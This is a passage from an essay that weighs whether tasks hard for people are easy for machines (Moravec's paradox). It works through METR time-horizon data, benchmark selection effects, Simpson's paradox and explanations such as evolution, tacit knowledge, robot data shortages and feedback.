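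If the proof is correct, it is new to everyone, whereas the crows and the ARC-AGI-3 players only had to find something new to them. But it could still combine methods that mathematicians already use, as most published proofs of new theorems do.

Companies also choose which successes to announce, so a few solved problems are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom's test is more informative because it counts failures too. They gave GPT-6 Astra 68 unsolved problems, and it solved about two. Even that is impressive, since mathematicians had failed to solve any, but the same model had solved nearly all the Tier 4 problems, whose answers were known. Both sets are closed tasks, so the simplest form of the narrowness account doesn't explain such a large difference.

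AI systems may have a low success rate on famous open problems because they lack the creativity to find new methods. People have presumably tried existing methods on these problems, so those still unsolved are more likely to need a new one. Another possible explanation is that the problems are harder in other ways. A solution may be very long, or may require knowledge from fields that few people know together. The low success rate alone isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

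### Lack of creativity or lack of practice?

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had found methods for the games in ARC-AGI-3 that nobody had given it for those particular games, and it had also discovered the order of the hidden bolts. The games are small and easy for people, but in March, models that could write complicated programs scored less than 1% on them. Those scores looked like strong evidence that AI systems can't find new methods. If that inability had caused the low scores, it could not have disappeared by September.

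The simple narrowness account does not easily explain the same result. It predicts failure because the player starts without the rules or the goal, which should make the games at least partly open-ended. Its defenders can point out that the mechanics are fixed and the actions few, and ARC Prize itself calls the games "closed-ended". But this description would have been just as true in March, when the models failed, so it does not by itself explain why they later succeeded.

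The amended version, which adds training as a factor, does better because it can explain why progress on ARC-AGI-3 was so fast once the format was public, why Claude Opus 5 gained less on Ning's puzzles, and why the models in CreativityBench did worst with rare uses of objects. It could hold even if GPT-6 Astra memorised nothing. Wide practice at exploring games could have taught the model a general way of exploring new ones, much as CLIP learned to recognise chairs from unusual angles.

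RoboQuest is harder to explain in this way. The models have the basic knowledge that things are kept in drawers, and they could open most of the drawers they tried. They left others shut because they had stopped searching or settled on an answer too soon. People call both finding a method and continuing to try others when the first ones fail creative, but the models of late 2026 seem to have made more progress in the first ability than in the second. This part of the creativity account still has support, though the cause could also be a lack of practice, as with the research agents.

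## Does difficulty for humans predict difficulty for machines?

ActiveVision, ARC-AGI-3 and the robot trials each cover a few kinds of task, but the reversal account is a claim about tasks in general. To test it directly, researchers would have to rate how hard a large, varied sample of tasks is for people and for machines, then correlate the two ratings. A correlation near −1 would confirm the reversal account. A correlation near +1 would mean that people and machines find the same tasks hard, and a correlation of 0 would mean that one rating does not help predict the other.

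### The tasks nobody talks about

Arvind Narayanan writes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested whether difficulty for humans predicts difficulty for machines. The paradox is that tasks that are hard for humans tend to be easy for AI, and vice versa. He thinks it looks true because AI researchers pay attention to only two of the four possible kinds of task.

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
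|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Programmers solve thousands of tasks like tic-tac-toe every day, and nobody remarks on it. Few serious researchers work on predicting stock prices, because they make no progress. Football interests researchers because people show that it can be done, and web search interests them because it is so useful. A researcher who thinks only of examples like football and web search will see a strong negative correlation between difficulty for humans and difficulty for machines, whether or not one exists among tasks in general.

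An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there are 100 tasks, 25 in each box of the table. When half the tasks are easy and half are hard for people, and the same is true for machines, the correlation is the share of tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, minus the share that are easy for only one.

| Tasks in each box where they agree | Tasks in each box where they disagree | Correlation |
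|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 50/100 − 50/100 = 0 |
| 5 | 25 | 10/60 − 50/60 = −0.67 |
| 0 | 25 | 0/50 − 50/50 = −1 |

Human difficulty doesn't predict machine difficulty in the full set, but if researchers forget four-fifths of the dull tasks, where people and machines agree, they will see a correlation of −0.67. The same figure can arise even when people and machines mostly agree. With 40 tasks in each box where they agree and 10 in each of the others, the true correlation is +0.6. If researchers remember only two of each 40, they will again see 4/24 − 20/24 = −0.67.

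Narayanan doesn't estimate how many tasks actually fall in each box, and it is hard to see how anyone could. Each box could hold an unlimited number of tasks, and there is no rule for whether judging a picture's brightness and judging its redness count as one task or two. His argument therefore removes much of the support for the reversal account without supporting the opposite view. Football was still hard for machines and easy for children, even if many dull tasks were left off the list.

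Which box a task belongs in can also be unclear. Narayanan counts thousands of "NP-complete" problems as hard for machines. Nobody knows a method that solves these problems quickly in every case, and mathematicians strongly suspect that none exists. One example is deciding whether a van can visit every town on a list within a given distance. If the list is long enough, finding a perfect answer can be impractical for any computer. But route-planning programs handle far more towns than a person could, so machines are good at this compared with people.

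Which tasks are hard for machines also changes over time. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, but stopped after neural networks became good at recognising objects in about 2012. Most of the scientific ideas behind those networks already existed when Moravec published *Mind Children* in 1988. Some of the tasks he listed as hard for machines were hard because computers were still too slow.

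Narayanan thinks that whether a domain is closed or open matters much more than how hard people find it, and says five or six decades of evidence support this. His view is close to the narrowness account. But he hasn't drawn a fair sample of closed and open tasks either, so his objection to the paradox also applies to his own rule.

### What Newell called a myth

Allen Newell, who helped write the Logic Theorist, had rejected the idea five years before *Mind Children*. In *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence* (1983), he traces it to a split among researchers between about 1955 and 1965. One group built systems based on continuous quantities, often with the brain as a guide, and worked on recognising printed characters, speech and pictures. The other wrote programs that manipulated symbols, and worked on games, theorems and puzzles. Each chose tasks that suited its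 methods. By 1971 the two groups had separated so much that the main AI conference decided to stop accepting papers purely about pattern recognition.

The people writing symbolic programs thought recognition was shallow compared with proving theorems. For that reason, Newell writes, "a myth grew up" that the higher reasoning functions were fairly easy to automate, while those people share with other animals were very difficult. On that view, recognition was the foundation of intelligence, with problem-solving as an extra.

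Newell gives no measurements to show that the myth is false. He also warns that he is a partisan, and he worked on the problem-solving that the myth belittled. But his history exposes a weakness in the early evidence. If one group works on theorems with symbolic programs and another works on pictures with networks, a difference in their results could come from the methods as well as the tasks. The recognition group's best-known machine, the Perceptron, was an early neural network, and networks now do both kinds of task, including playing chess.

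### Tests chosen because models fail them

Modern tests have a selection problem too. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, warn that benchmark builders often pick tasks that current models do badly at compared with humans. The builders of two language benchmarks, HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, tested questions on the best models of the day and used the results to filter them. KidVis and ActiveVision are also designed to find gaps between people and models. Such a test can prove that a weakness exists, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how common these tasks are.

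Task selection can also favor models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) points out that benchmark tasks nearly always take few resources to run and mark, which makes them easy to train on. They are therefore probably easier for models than real work in the same field.

### Human time as a measure of difficulty

METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, has data on how hard the same tasks are for people and for AI models. Kwa and colleagues, most of whom work there, assembled 170 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. They measured human difficulty by the time a skilled person needs.

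| Task | Human time |
|---|---|
| Choose which of four files is a shell script | 3 seconds |
| Find a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute |
| Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes |
| Write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes |
| Make a program for testing financial trades run 30 times faster | 8 hours |

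The people who set these times were professionals with about five years' experience on average. They made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and METR averaged the times of the successful attempts. For 21 tasks it had to rely on researchers' estimates. Each model tried each task about eight times.

The time a task takes isn't quite the same as its difficulty, since copying out a telephone directory takes days but requires no skill. METR tries to exclude such cases. It counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as one-hour tasks, because people could divide them up. A true long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair reveals a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand.

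For each model, Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β × (log *h* − log *t*)), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*x*</sup>)

- *p* is the model's chance of completing a task.
- *t* is the time the task takes a skilled person.
- *h* is the model's 50% time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is one half.
- β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

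Because of the logarithms, going from one minute to two has the same effect as going from one hour to two. With logarithms to base 2, the bracket is the number of times *t* must double to reach *h*.

On this older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, or 289 minutes, and an 80% horizon of only 27 minutes, as The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Those two numbers are enough to draw the whole curve:

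1. From 27 minutes to 289 is 3.42 doublings, because log₂(289/27) = 3.42.
2. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, and σ(*x*) is 0.8 when *x* is the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386.
3. The slope β is therefore 1.386 / 3.42 = 0.405.
4. A one-hour task is 2.27 doublings below the horizon, and 0.405 × 2.27 = 0.92.
5. σ(0.92) is about 0.71, so the model should complete about 71% of attempts at one-hour tasks.

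The same curve gives 43% at eight hours. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by only about a third. METR puts the average slope for the models it had tested on these tasks at about 0.6, which would cut them by nearly half. Human time was therefore a weaker guide to this model's failures than to those of most earlier models. The 71% also comes mainly from the curve, because few tasks were about that length. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 between one and four hours.

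### How good is the prediction?

Across the whole set of tasks, how long a task takes humans predicts the models' success well. Kwa and colleagues found that the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in the models' average success rate. METR's summary of the study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), calls expert time "strongly predictive" of success. The models fail most on the tasks that take experts longest, which is the opposite of what the reversal account predicts.

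However, most of these are expert tasks, and nearly all are closed-ended, with answers that a program checks. They can show that programming tasks that are harder for people are also harder for machines, but not whether programming is easier for machines than clearing a table.

For a single task, the prediction is much weaker. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Something other than length must separate the tasks it always completed from those it never did.

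*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 AI systems on METR's newer set of 228 tasks. A system's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if how long a task takes humans were all that mattered.

They also estimated how hard each task was for the AI systems from the systems' results, and compared this with the time humans took. The two rose together over most of the range, but difficulty for the systems hardly changed, on average, across tasks that take a programmer between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

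METR suggests that longer tasks are harder because models have more trouble linking many actions together than performing any one of them. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explores a simple version of this idea, in which a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate would then halve each time the task grew longer by a fixed amount, the half-life. With a half-life of 289 minutes, Claude Opus 4.5 should have succeeded on 80% of 93-minute tasks, but its measured success rate had already fallen to 80% at 27 minutes. Accumulated slips therefore can't fully explain this model's failures, and some fairly short tasks must also have been very difficult for it.

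A task's measured difficulty also depends on which people are timed. On a small set of METR's own programming jobs, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. The models' results were consistent with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. A "two-hour task" in METR's sense is therefore one that takes a capable newcomer two hours.

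### The top of the scale

METR warns that horizon measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To estimate a model's horizon, it needs both tasks the model usually completes and tasks it usually fails, and by 2026 it was running out of tasks that models usually fail. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*).

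METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, and described the results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. Models remained weaker at tasks needing judgment than at programming, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

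Open-ended work seems to be harder for AI than the time it takes humans would suggest. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or surroundings that change during the work. Among tasks of equal length, models did worse on the messier ones, although they were improving at about the same rate on messier and less messy tasks. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that the horizon for real work inside those companies is far shorter than METR's. Real work there may also differ from METR's tasks in other ways, so messiness may not explain the whole gap.

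### Other kinds of task

METR's 2025 comparison across domains used nine existing benchmarks, mostly with scores that others had published. Models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on mathematics contests, science questions and programming, but their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on OSWorld and WebArena, which test using a computer through its screen or a web browser. A model that could usually complete a programming task that takes a person an hour might fail at clicking through menus for a task that takes a person a couple of minutes.

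According to Epoch AI, people took a median of about 112 seconds per OSWorld task and succeeded about 73% of the time, while the best systems at the time scored a little over 40%. The OSWorld researchers found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of the failures they sampled, often after the model had planned the right steps. These failures resemble those of the robots that could choose the right next step but couldn't carry it out precisely.

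These figures are out of date, since METR also found that horizons for computer use were growing about as fast as those for software, roughly two years behind. They are also rough, because METR had only overall scores for OSWorld and had to assume that success fell with task length as steeply as on its own tasks.

METR checked how closely difficulty followed length wherever the data allowed it. The relationship varied a great deal.

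| Benchmark | Measure of length or size | Relationship with model failure |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming puzzles) | Estimated human time | Strong |
| METR's own software tasks | Mostly measured human time | Strong |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | Experts' reported time | Strong for GPT-4 Turbo, weak for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Video-MME (questions about videos) | Length of the video | Weak |
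| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | Price of the job | Not significant for o1 |

The strong result for LiveCodeBench is less reliable than it looks, because the human times came from one researcher's rule of thumb of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard puzzles. The last two rows aren't fair tests of human difficulty, because people can skip to the relevant scene in a video and clients may pay more for an urgent job.

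The video results suggest that a task's length matters more when it adds steps that depend on earlier ones, as it usually does in programming. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. The longer videos gave it far more to look at, but METR suspects that the questions needed about the same number of steps.

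Ord mentions exceptions to METR's scale in both directions. Models can fail at simple spatial reasoning that people do quickly, and they can do in moments some work that would take a person an extremely long time. Epoch AI gives the example of finding a fact in documents that most people would need days to read.

### How both patterns can hold

Longer tasks can be harder for machines within every domain, even if machines do worst in the domains where people are quickest. The table uses invented figures for one model that programs well but has trouble following tangled lines in a picture.

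| Task | Human time | Model's failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a short line | 15 seconds | 50% |
| Follow a longer line | 1 minute | 70% |
| Follow a very long line | 4 minutes | 90% |
| Fix a simple bug | 16 minutes | 10% |
| Add a feature | 64 minutes | 30% |
| Rewrite a component | 256 minutes | 50% |

Within each domain, the model's failure rate rises by 20 percentage points whenever human time quadruples, so the correlation between failure rate and the logarithm of human time is +1. Across all six tasks, the correlation is −0.38, because the programming tasks all take people longer than the line-following tasks, yet the model fails at them less often, on average 30% of the time compared with 70%. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

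The model's time horizon is 256 minutes for programming but 15 seconds for following lines. Without making any arithmetic error, a reader would conclude from the programming results alone that human difficulty predicts machine difficulty almost perfectly, and from the domain averages alone that Moravec was right.

Suppose we add two of the dull tasks that Narayanan says researchers forget: judging a picture's brightness, which takes people about one second and which the model always gets right, and forecasting a stock price, which takes an analyst 68 hours and which the model always gets wrong. The correlation for the whole set would rise from −0.38 to +0.48, although the model is the same.

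The overall relationship should therefore be weak when researchers combine many kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that how long a task takes humans poorly predicted AI success across a broad range of economically useful tasks. Large differences between domains or inaccurate estimates of human time could explain this.

How hard people find a new task is therefore useful for predicting a model's performance mainly when the task is compared with similar ones. If a model can reliably make small repairs to a program, the time a programmer would need for a bigger repair is a reasonable guide to the model's chances. The time a person would need to tidy a kitchen is almost no guide, even if it is the same number of minutes, because the model's horizon there could be hundreds of times shorter. The reversal account is wrong as a general rule,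 but it is right that some domains differ in a way human difficulty alone can't explain.

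## Why might instinctive skills be harder to build than expert ones?

A general-purpose model can do hours of skilled programming and still fail to stand two bottles upright. Researchers have attributed this to evolution, people's weakness at expert tasks, the difficulty of putting skills into words, a shortage of data and a lack of clear feedback. Several of these explanations could be right at once, but they lead to different predictions about which tasks will stay hard.

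### Old skills and new ones

In *Mind Children*, Moravec argued that seeing and moving look easy because everyone inherits the ability to do them extremely well. He wrote that the parts of the brain responsible contain "a billion years of experience" of surviving in the world. Abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and he considered it "not all that intrinsically difficult". On this view, matching human sight and movement is harder than beating people at chess because natural selection has refined those physical skills for far longer than abstract thought.

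If Moravec is right, the older a skill is, the harder it should be to build. In 2024, Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, linked this to how much people differ in their skills. Nearly everyone can cross a room and pick up a cup, but people vary enormously at mathematics, probably because natural selection has had so little time to work on it.

Moravec also tried to work out how much computing the old skills need, starting from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The calculation in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) has four steps:

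1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. Each reports edges or movement in one small patch of the image, about ten times a second.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement.
3. Matching the retina therefore takes 1,000,000 × 10 × 100, or a billion, instructions a second.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take about 10¹⁴ instructions a second.

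People can use hardly any of their brain's computing power for deliberate calculation. *Power and Presence* (Moravec, 1998) puts a person's speed at general-purpose calculation below one instruction a second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a chess position, so Deep Blue's 200 million positions a second were equivalent to about 3 × 10¹² instructions a second, or a thirtieth of his estimate. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why Kasparov and Deep Blue were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a third would have sounded plausible too if Deep Blue had needed ten times the computing power.

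The estimate for the retina is also doubtful. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, pointed out that the retina does more than detect edges and movement. It also anticipates where moving objects will go and adapts to changes in light. Neural networks that imitate its output more fully need roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computing as Moravec allowed. Carlsmith's best guess, based mainly on the signals between neurons, is that 10¹⁵ operations a second are probably enough to match the whole brain. That is only about ten times Moravec's figure, but Carlsmith stressed that the science was far from settled.

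Early AI programs may have done better at chess than at vision because vision researchers were attempting a harder task with far weaker computers. According to Moravec, most AI programs from 1960 to 1990 ran on computers that did about a million instructions a second, a thousandth of what he thought was needed to match the retina alone. Chess was an exception because computer companies lent or built their best machines for it.

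But computing power can't be the whole explanation. Grace (2015) calculated that if Moravec's estimate was right and hardware mattered much more than software, computers able to replace a worker paid $100 an hour would have become cheaper than the worker in about 2009. Computers did not replace workers on a large scale then, so either the estimate was too low or somebody still had to find the right software.

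### What the genome builds in

Evolution may have already produced some of the software behind instinctive skills. Zador (2019) argued in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* that most animal behaviour does not come from clever learning. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents.

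Neural networks have to learn from examples what animals are born with. Zador mentions a network that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. A child who asked one question every second, day and night, would need nearly four months to collect as many answers.

The genome can't contain a complete plan of the brain, though. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and at least 10¹⁴ connections between them. Specifying which neuron a connection leads to takes about 37 bits, because 2³⁷ is a little more than 10¹¹. The full list would take at least 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, or about 460,000 gigabytes, but the human genome can hold only about one gigabyte. Moravec had noticed the same mismatch in *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (1998). Zador concludes that the genome must hold rules for wiring a brain, such as repeating one small circuit many times. He calls the genome's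 limited capacity the genomic bottleneck.

So the wiring rules that evolution built in must be fairly short, and the hard part was finding them. Natural selection tested such rules on quadrillions of animals. Each animal then learned the details of its own surroundings, such as which faces belong to its companions. Training a network from random weights has to replace both evolution and an animal's own learning, and Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would describe it about as well as "supervised learning".

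If he is right, networks should learn instinctive skills faster when their builders give them a suitable starting structure. Convolutional networks are some evidence for this. Their design borrows from the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes signals from the eyes, and they produced the advance in image recognition in 2012.

Zador's expectations about the order of progress have held up less well. He thought human-level intelligence might be only a small step beyond a mouse's, so he proposed the mouse as the next goal. He wrote that networks at the time could not approach a four-year-old at language or reasoning. General-purpose models have since become very good at language and mathematics without first matching a mouse's ability to move around. This fits Moravec's claim that skills that evolved more recently are easier to build, but counts against the idea that machines must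 acquire the older ones first.

A built-in skill also gives people only a temporary advantage over machines. Each animal has to learn for itself, but, as Moravec pointed out, engineers can copy what one robot has learned to any number of others. Once someone has developed software for tidying a kitchen, other robots won't need to learn the skill from scratch.

### Can reasoning stand alone?

Narayanan disputes the other half of Moravec's story, that reasoning is easy for machines. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, he notes that Moravec had in mind programs such as STRIPS, from the 1970s, which used symbols and logical rules to plan tasks like stacking blocks. These programs worked only in closed and very narrow settings. Reasoning in the real world needs common sense, which is on the usual list of things that are easy for people and hard for machines. The paradox therefore implies that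 reasoning is easy for machines even though it depends on something that is hard for them.

Narayanan speculates that abstract reasoning, though new in evolutionary terms, may depend on abilities that animal brains acquired over hundreds of millions of years rather than being a separate skill. If so, nobody could build a good general reasoner without also building many of those older abilities.

GPT-6 Astra is evidence against this suggestion. It solved nearly all the hardest FrontierMath problems but could hardly ever build a tower of blocks, so at least some abstract reasoning can exist without an animal's physical skills. Narayanan could reply that the mathematics problems were closed, and that AI agents have had weak results on open-ended research, as he would expect. He could add that the model learned from text by people who had bodies and common sense, and may have picked up some of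 what it needed from them.

### Are people just bad at chess?

Machines might also do well at expert tasks because people do them badly. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers takes a few million very simple operations. The task isn't inherently difficult, but human brains are very poorly suited to it. *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* (Newman, 2025) estimates that a person would need weeks, and that a cheap smartphone can multiply more such pairs in a second than a person could in a lifetime.

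Scott Alexander compares the brain to a locked gaming computer in *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017). A girl's parents have set her $5,000 computer to run only Minecraft, so when she needs a calculator for her homework, she builds one out of blocks inside the game. It does only a few operations a second, however fast the computer is. The brain might likewise have circuits built for things like swinging through trees, but only a slow, improvised way of doing arithmetic or chess. Great chess players often report simply seeing patterns on the board, and they may have found a way to use more of the fast circuits.

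If this explanation is right, machines should overtake people early at tasks that don't suit the brain, and then far outperform them. Arithmetic fits this prediction, but chess fits it less well, as Newman acknowledges, because even a machine built specially for chess beat Kasparov only narrowly. He thinks the brain is reasonably good at the patterns in chess but bad at exploring thousands of separate lines of play.

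Go is harder to explain this way. In 1997, according to Alexander, the best Go program won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it a head start of 11 stones. Nobody would have said then that people were bad at Go. If we say it now only because AlphaGo won, we are restating the result rather than explaining it. Multiplication doesn't have this problem because we can count the operations it needs without looking at how well anyone does it. Nobody knows how to make a similar count for writing a program or designing an experiment.

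Alexander raises self-driving cars as an objection to his own idea. Driving means recognising objects and steering around them, so it ought to use the brain's fast circuits, and machines should have struggled to match even a poor driver. In 2017, he thought they were already better than the worst human drivers but had been stuck below the best for some time. Narayanan now writes that self-driving cars are much safer than people. Safety isn't purely a measure of skill, since a car never gets drunk or tired, but people's natural ability at driving clearly did not keep it out of reach for machines.

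### Skills nobody can describe

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell." People recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't list the measurements that identify it. The labour economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain which jobs computers had taken over. Programmers had to write down every step of a task to automate it, so they couldn't automate tasks whose steps nobody could state.

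This obstacle affects both expert tasks and instinctive skills. Bookkeeping takes training, but its rules are explicit, and computers took over much of it. Autor found that abstract work that calls for persuasion, intuition or creativity had been hard to automate, and so had manual work in varied surroundings, such as cleaning. Professionals with long training mostly do the abstract work, and people with very little training do the manual work. Computers had mainly replaced routine work in the middle of the pay scale. That pattern contradicts the reversal account, which would have put professionals at risk before clerks.

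Autor saw two ways around the paradox and doubted both, as John Danaher explains in a commentary for the IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of new technology. One is to simplify the surroundings until the task no longer needs unspoken knowledge. Amazon did this in its warehouses, where robots carry whole shelves across a floor laid out for them. People still picked the goods off the shelves, so Amazon had not automated the difficult part.

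The other way is to let the machine learn from examples, as networks did to judge Go positions and recognise chairs. This has gone much better than Autor expected, and his outlook has changed too. In *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class*, Autor (2024) argues that AI could let more workers do jobs that require expertise.

Polanyi's paradox therefore explains well why Minsky's students needed years to program a block-builder, but it explains poorly why robots still struggle in 2026. It still matters when a recording leaves out part of the skill. A labelled photograph contains everything a network needs to imitate the person who labelled it, but a film of someone wringing out a cloth doesn't show how hard the fingers are pressing, and the person couldn't describe the pressure either.

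### The 100,000-year gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, has tried to quantify this shortage. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025), he estimates that a person would take around 100,000 years to read and view all the text and pictures used to train a large vision-language model. If a collection contained 12 trillion words, for example, someone reading 240 words a minute without sleeping would need 50 billion minutes, or about 95,000 years, to finish it.

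Training a robot requires video paired with the commands sent to its motors. The internet has almost none, so people have to record demonstrations one at a time. The largest collection Goldberg knew of held about one year of movement. He concludes that at a rate of one year of data per year, collecting as much training data as ChatGPT had would take 100,000 years.

The figure is useful as a measure of the gap but not as a forecast, because the rate of data collection can change. Ten thousand robots working day and night would record 100,000 years of movement in ten years. Xiaomi-Robotics-1 used 100,000 hours of data, or about 11 years, so if its data are comparable to Goldberg's, the gap has already shrunk to about 9,000 to one. The comparison is also rough, because nobody knows how many hours of reading are equivalent to an hour of folding towels.

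Many people in the industry expect data to solve the problem soon. According to The Robot Report, Elon Musk and Jensen Huang, the heads of Tesla and Nvidia, are among those who think human-shaped robots could perform surgery or work as butlers within a few years. The two main ways to get more data without steering robots by hand are simulation and video.

Simulation works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. Goldberg says it is unreliable for handling objects, which depends on tiny changes in friction, in the shape of soft materials and in where surfaces touch. An error of less than a millimetre can decide whether a robot carries a glass of water or drops it. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking or folding laundry, but a flat picture doesn't show exactly how the fingers moved in three dimensions. Goldberg doesn't expect anyone to work out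 how to recover those movements from video in the foreseeable future.

Goldberg prefers to put robots to work on one job at a time and record what they do. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, collected 22 robot-years of data in four years while its machines sorted more than 100 million packages. He therefore has a stake in this approach, but he still described the shortage of data as the main obstacle, especially for handling objects, in *Robotics, Art, and the 100,000-Year Data Gap* (Goldberg and Euchner, 2026).

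Moravec's explanation and the data explanation predict different results for walking and stacking cups. Animals walked on land for hundreds of millions of years before anyone stacked cups, so if older skills are harder to build, robots should be worse at walking. They are better at it, which fits the data explanation, since engineers can generate practice at walking but not at handling cups.

Children are a problem for Goldberg's explanation that robots lack data. By the age of two, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has had one year of waking experience, about as much as the largest robot data collection he describes, and can usually stack a few blocks. A shortage of data can explain the robots' failures only if robots also learn much less from each hour than children do. Zador argues that children start with wiring prepared by evolution, which would explain that difference.

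Knowledge from text and pictures can partly replace missing robot data, since general-purpose models stacked bowls without any robot training. This knowledge helped least with precise movements, so the lack of data probably explains clumsy handling better than it explains bad planning.

### Knowing whether an attempt worked

Practice is not much use to a machine without feedback on which attempts went well. AlphaZero played 44 million training games of chess at about 1,360 a second, and the rules settled each result immediately. A robot that practised tidying a kitchen as many times, at ten minutes an attempt, would need about 840 years. Somebody would also have to mess up the kitchen again before each attempt, and judging every attempt for one minute would take a person another 84 years without a break.

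Narayanan suggests that the same difficulty limits machines in expert work. A program can't write millions of legal arguments and find out immediately which are good, as it can with chess moves. Newman observes that tasks that are easier to measure tend to be easier to automate.

If this explanation is right, machines should do well at both expert and instinctive tasks when success is quick and easy to check, and badly when it isn't, however hard people find the tasks. This fits the gap between models' programming and research abilities. It also fits walking, since a simulator can easily detect that a robot has fallen.

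Recorded text provides feedback for learning conversation, even though conversations have no clear winner. Training can score a model on every word it predicts, which helps explain how models learned to write well without anyone defining good writing. Recorded demonstrations provide the same kind of feedback for robots, so the shortage of these recordings is partly a shortage of feedback.

The pattern may partly come from how people judge machines. Newman writes that the things machines can't do are increasingly the things that are hard to measure. We would see the same trend if machines were improving at everything but people could measure the improvement only on tasks with a clear score.

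ActiveVision is a more direct counterexample, since a program can instantly mark answers to its questions and the models still did very badly. But easy marking helps only if developers use it in training, and they may never have trained a model to follow ropes.

People don't get millions of marked attempts either. A law student becomes competent after a few years of comments from teachers and colleagues, and a child learns to put toys away with far less feedback. Poor feedback holds machines back only because their training methods need much more feedback than people do.

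### Which account each explanation supports

An explanation supports the reversal account if it implies that instinctive skills are hard for machines even in closed tasks, and the narrowness account if it implies that open-ended tasks are hard for machines even when they require expert skills.

| Explanation | What should be hard for machines | Account it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Skills that animals have had for a very long time, in closed or open form | Reversal |
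| Human weakness | Tasks that suit the human brain | Reversal |
| Tacit knowledge | Tasks whose steps nobody can write down, from judging a Go position to recognising a face | Neither |
| Shortage of data | Tasks with few usable recordings, including closed ones such as plugging in a charger on a test bench | Neither in its simple form, but it fits the narrowness account once that account includes training |
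| Lack of feedback | Tasks without a quick and cheap check, from legal argument to tidying a kitchen | Narrowness |
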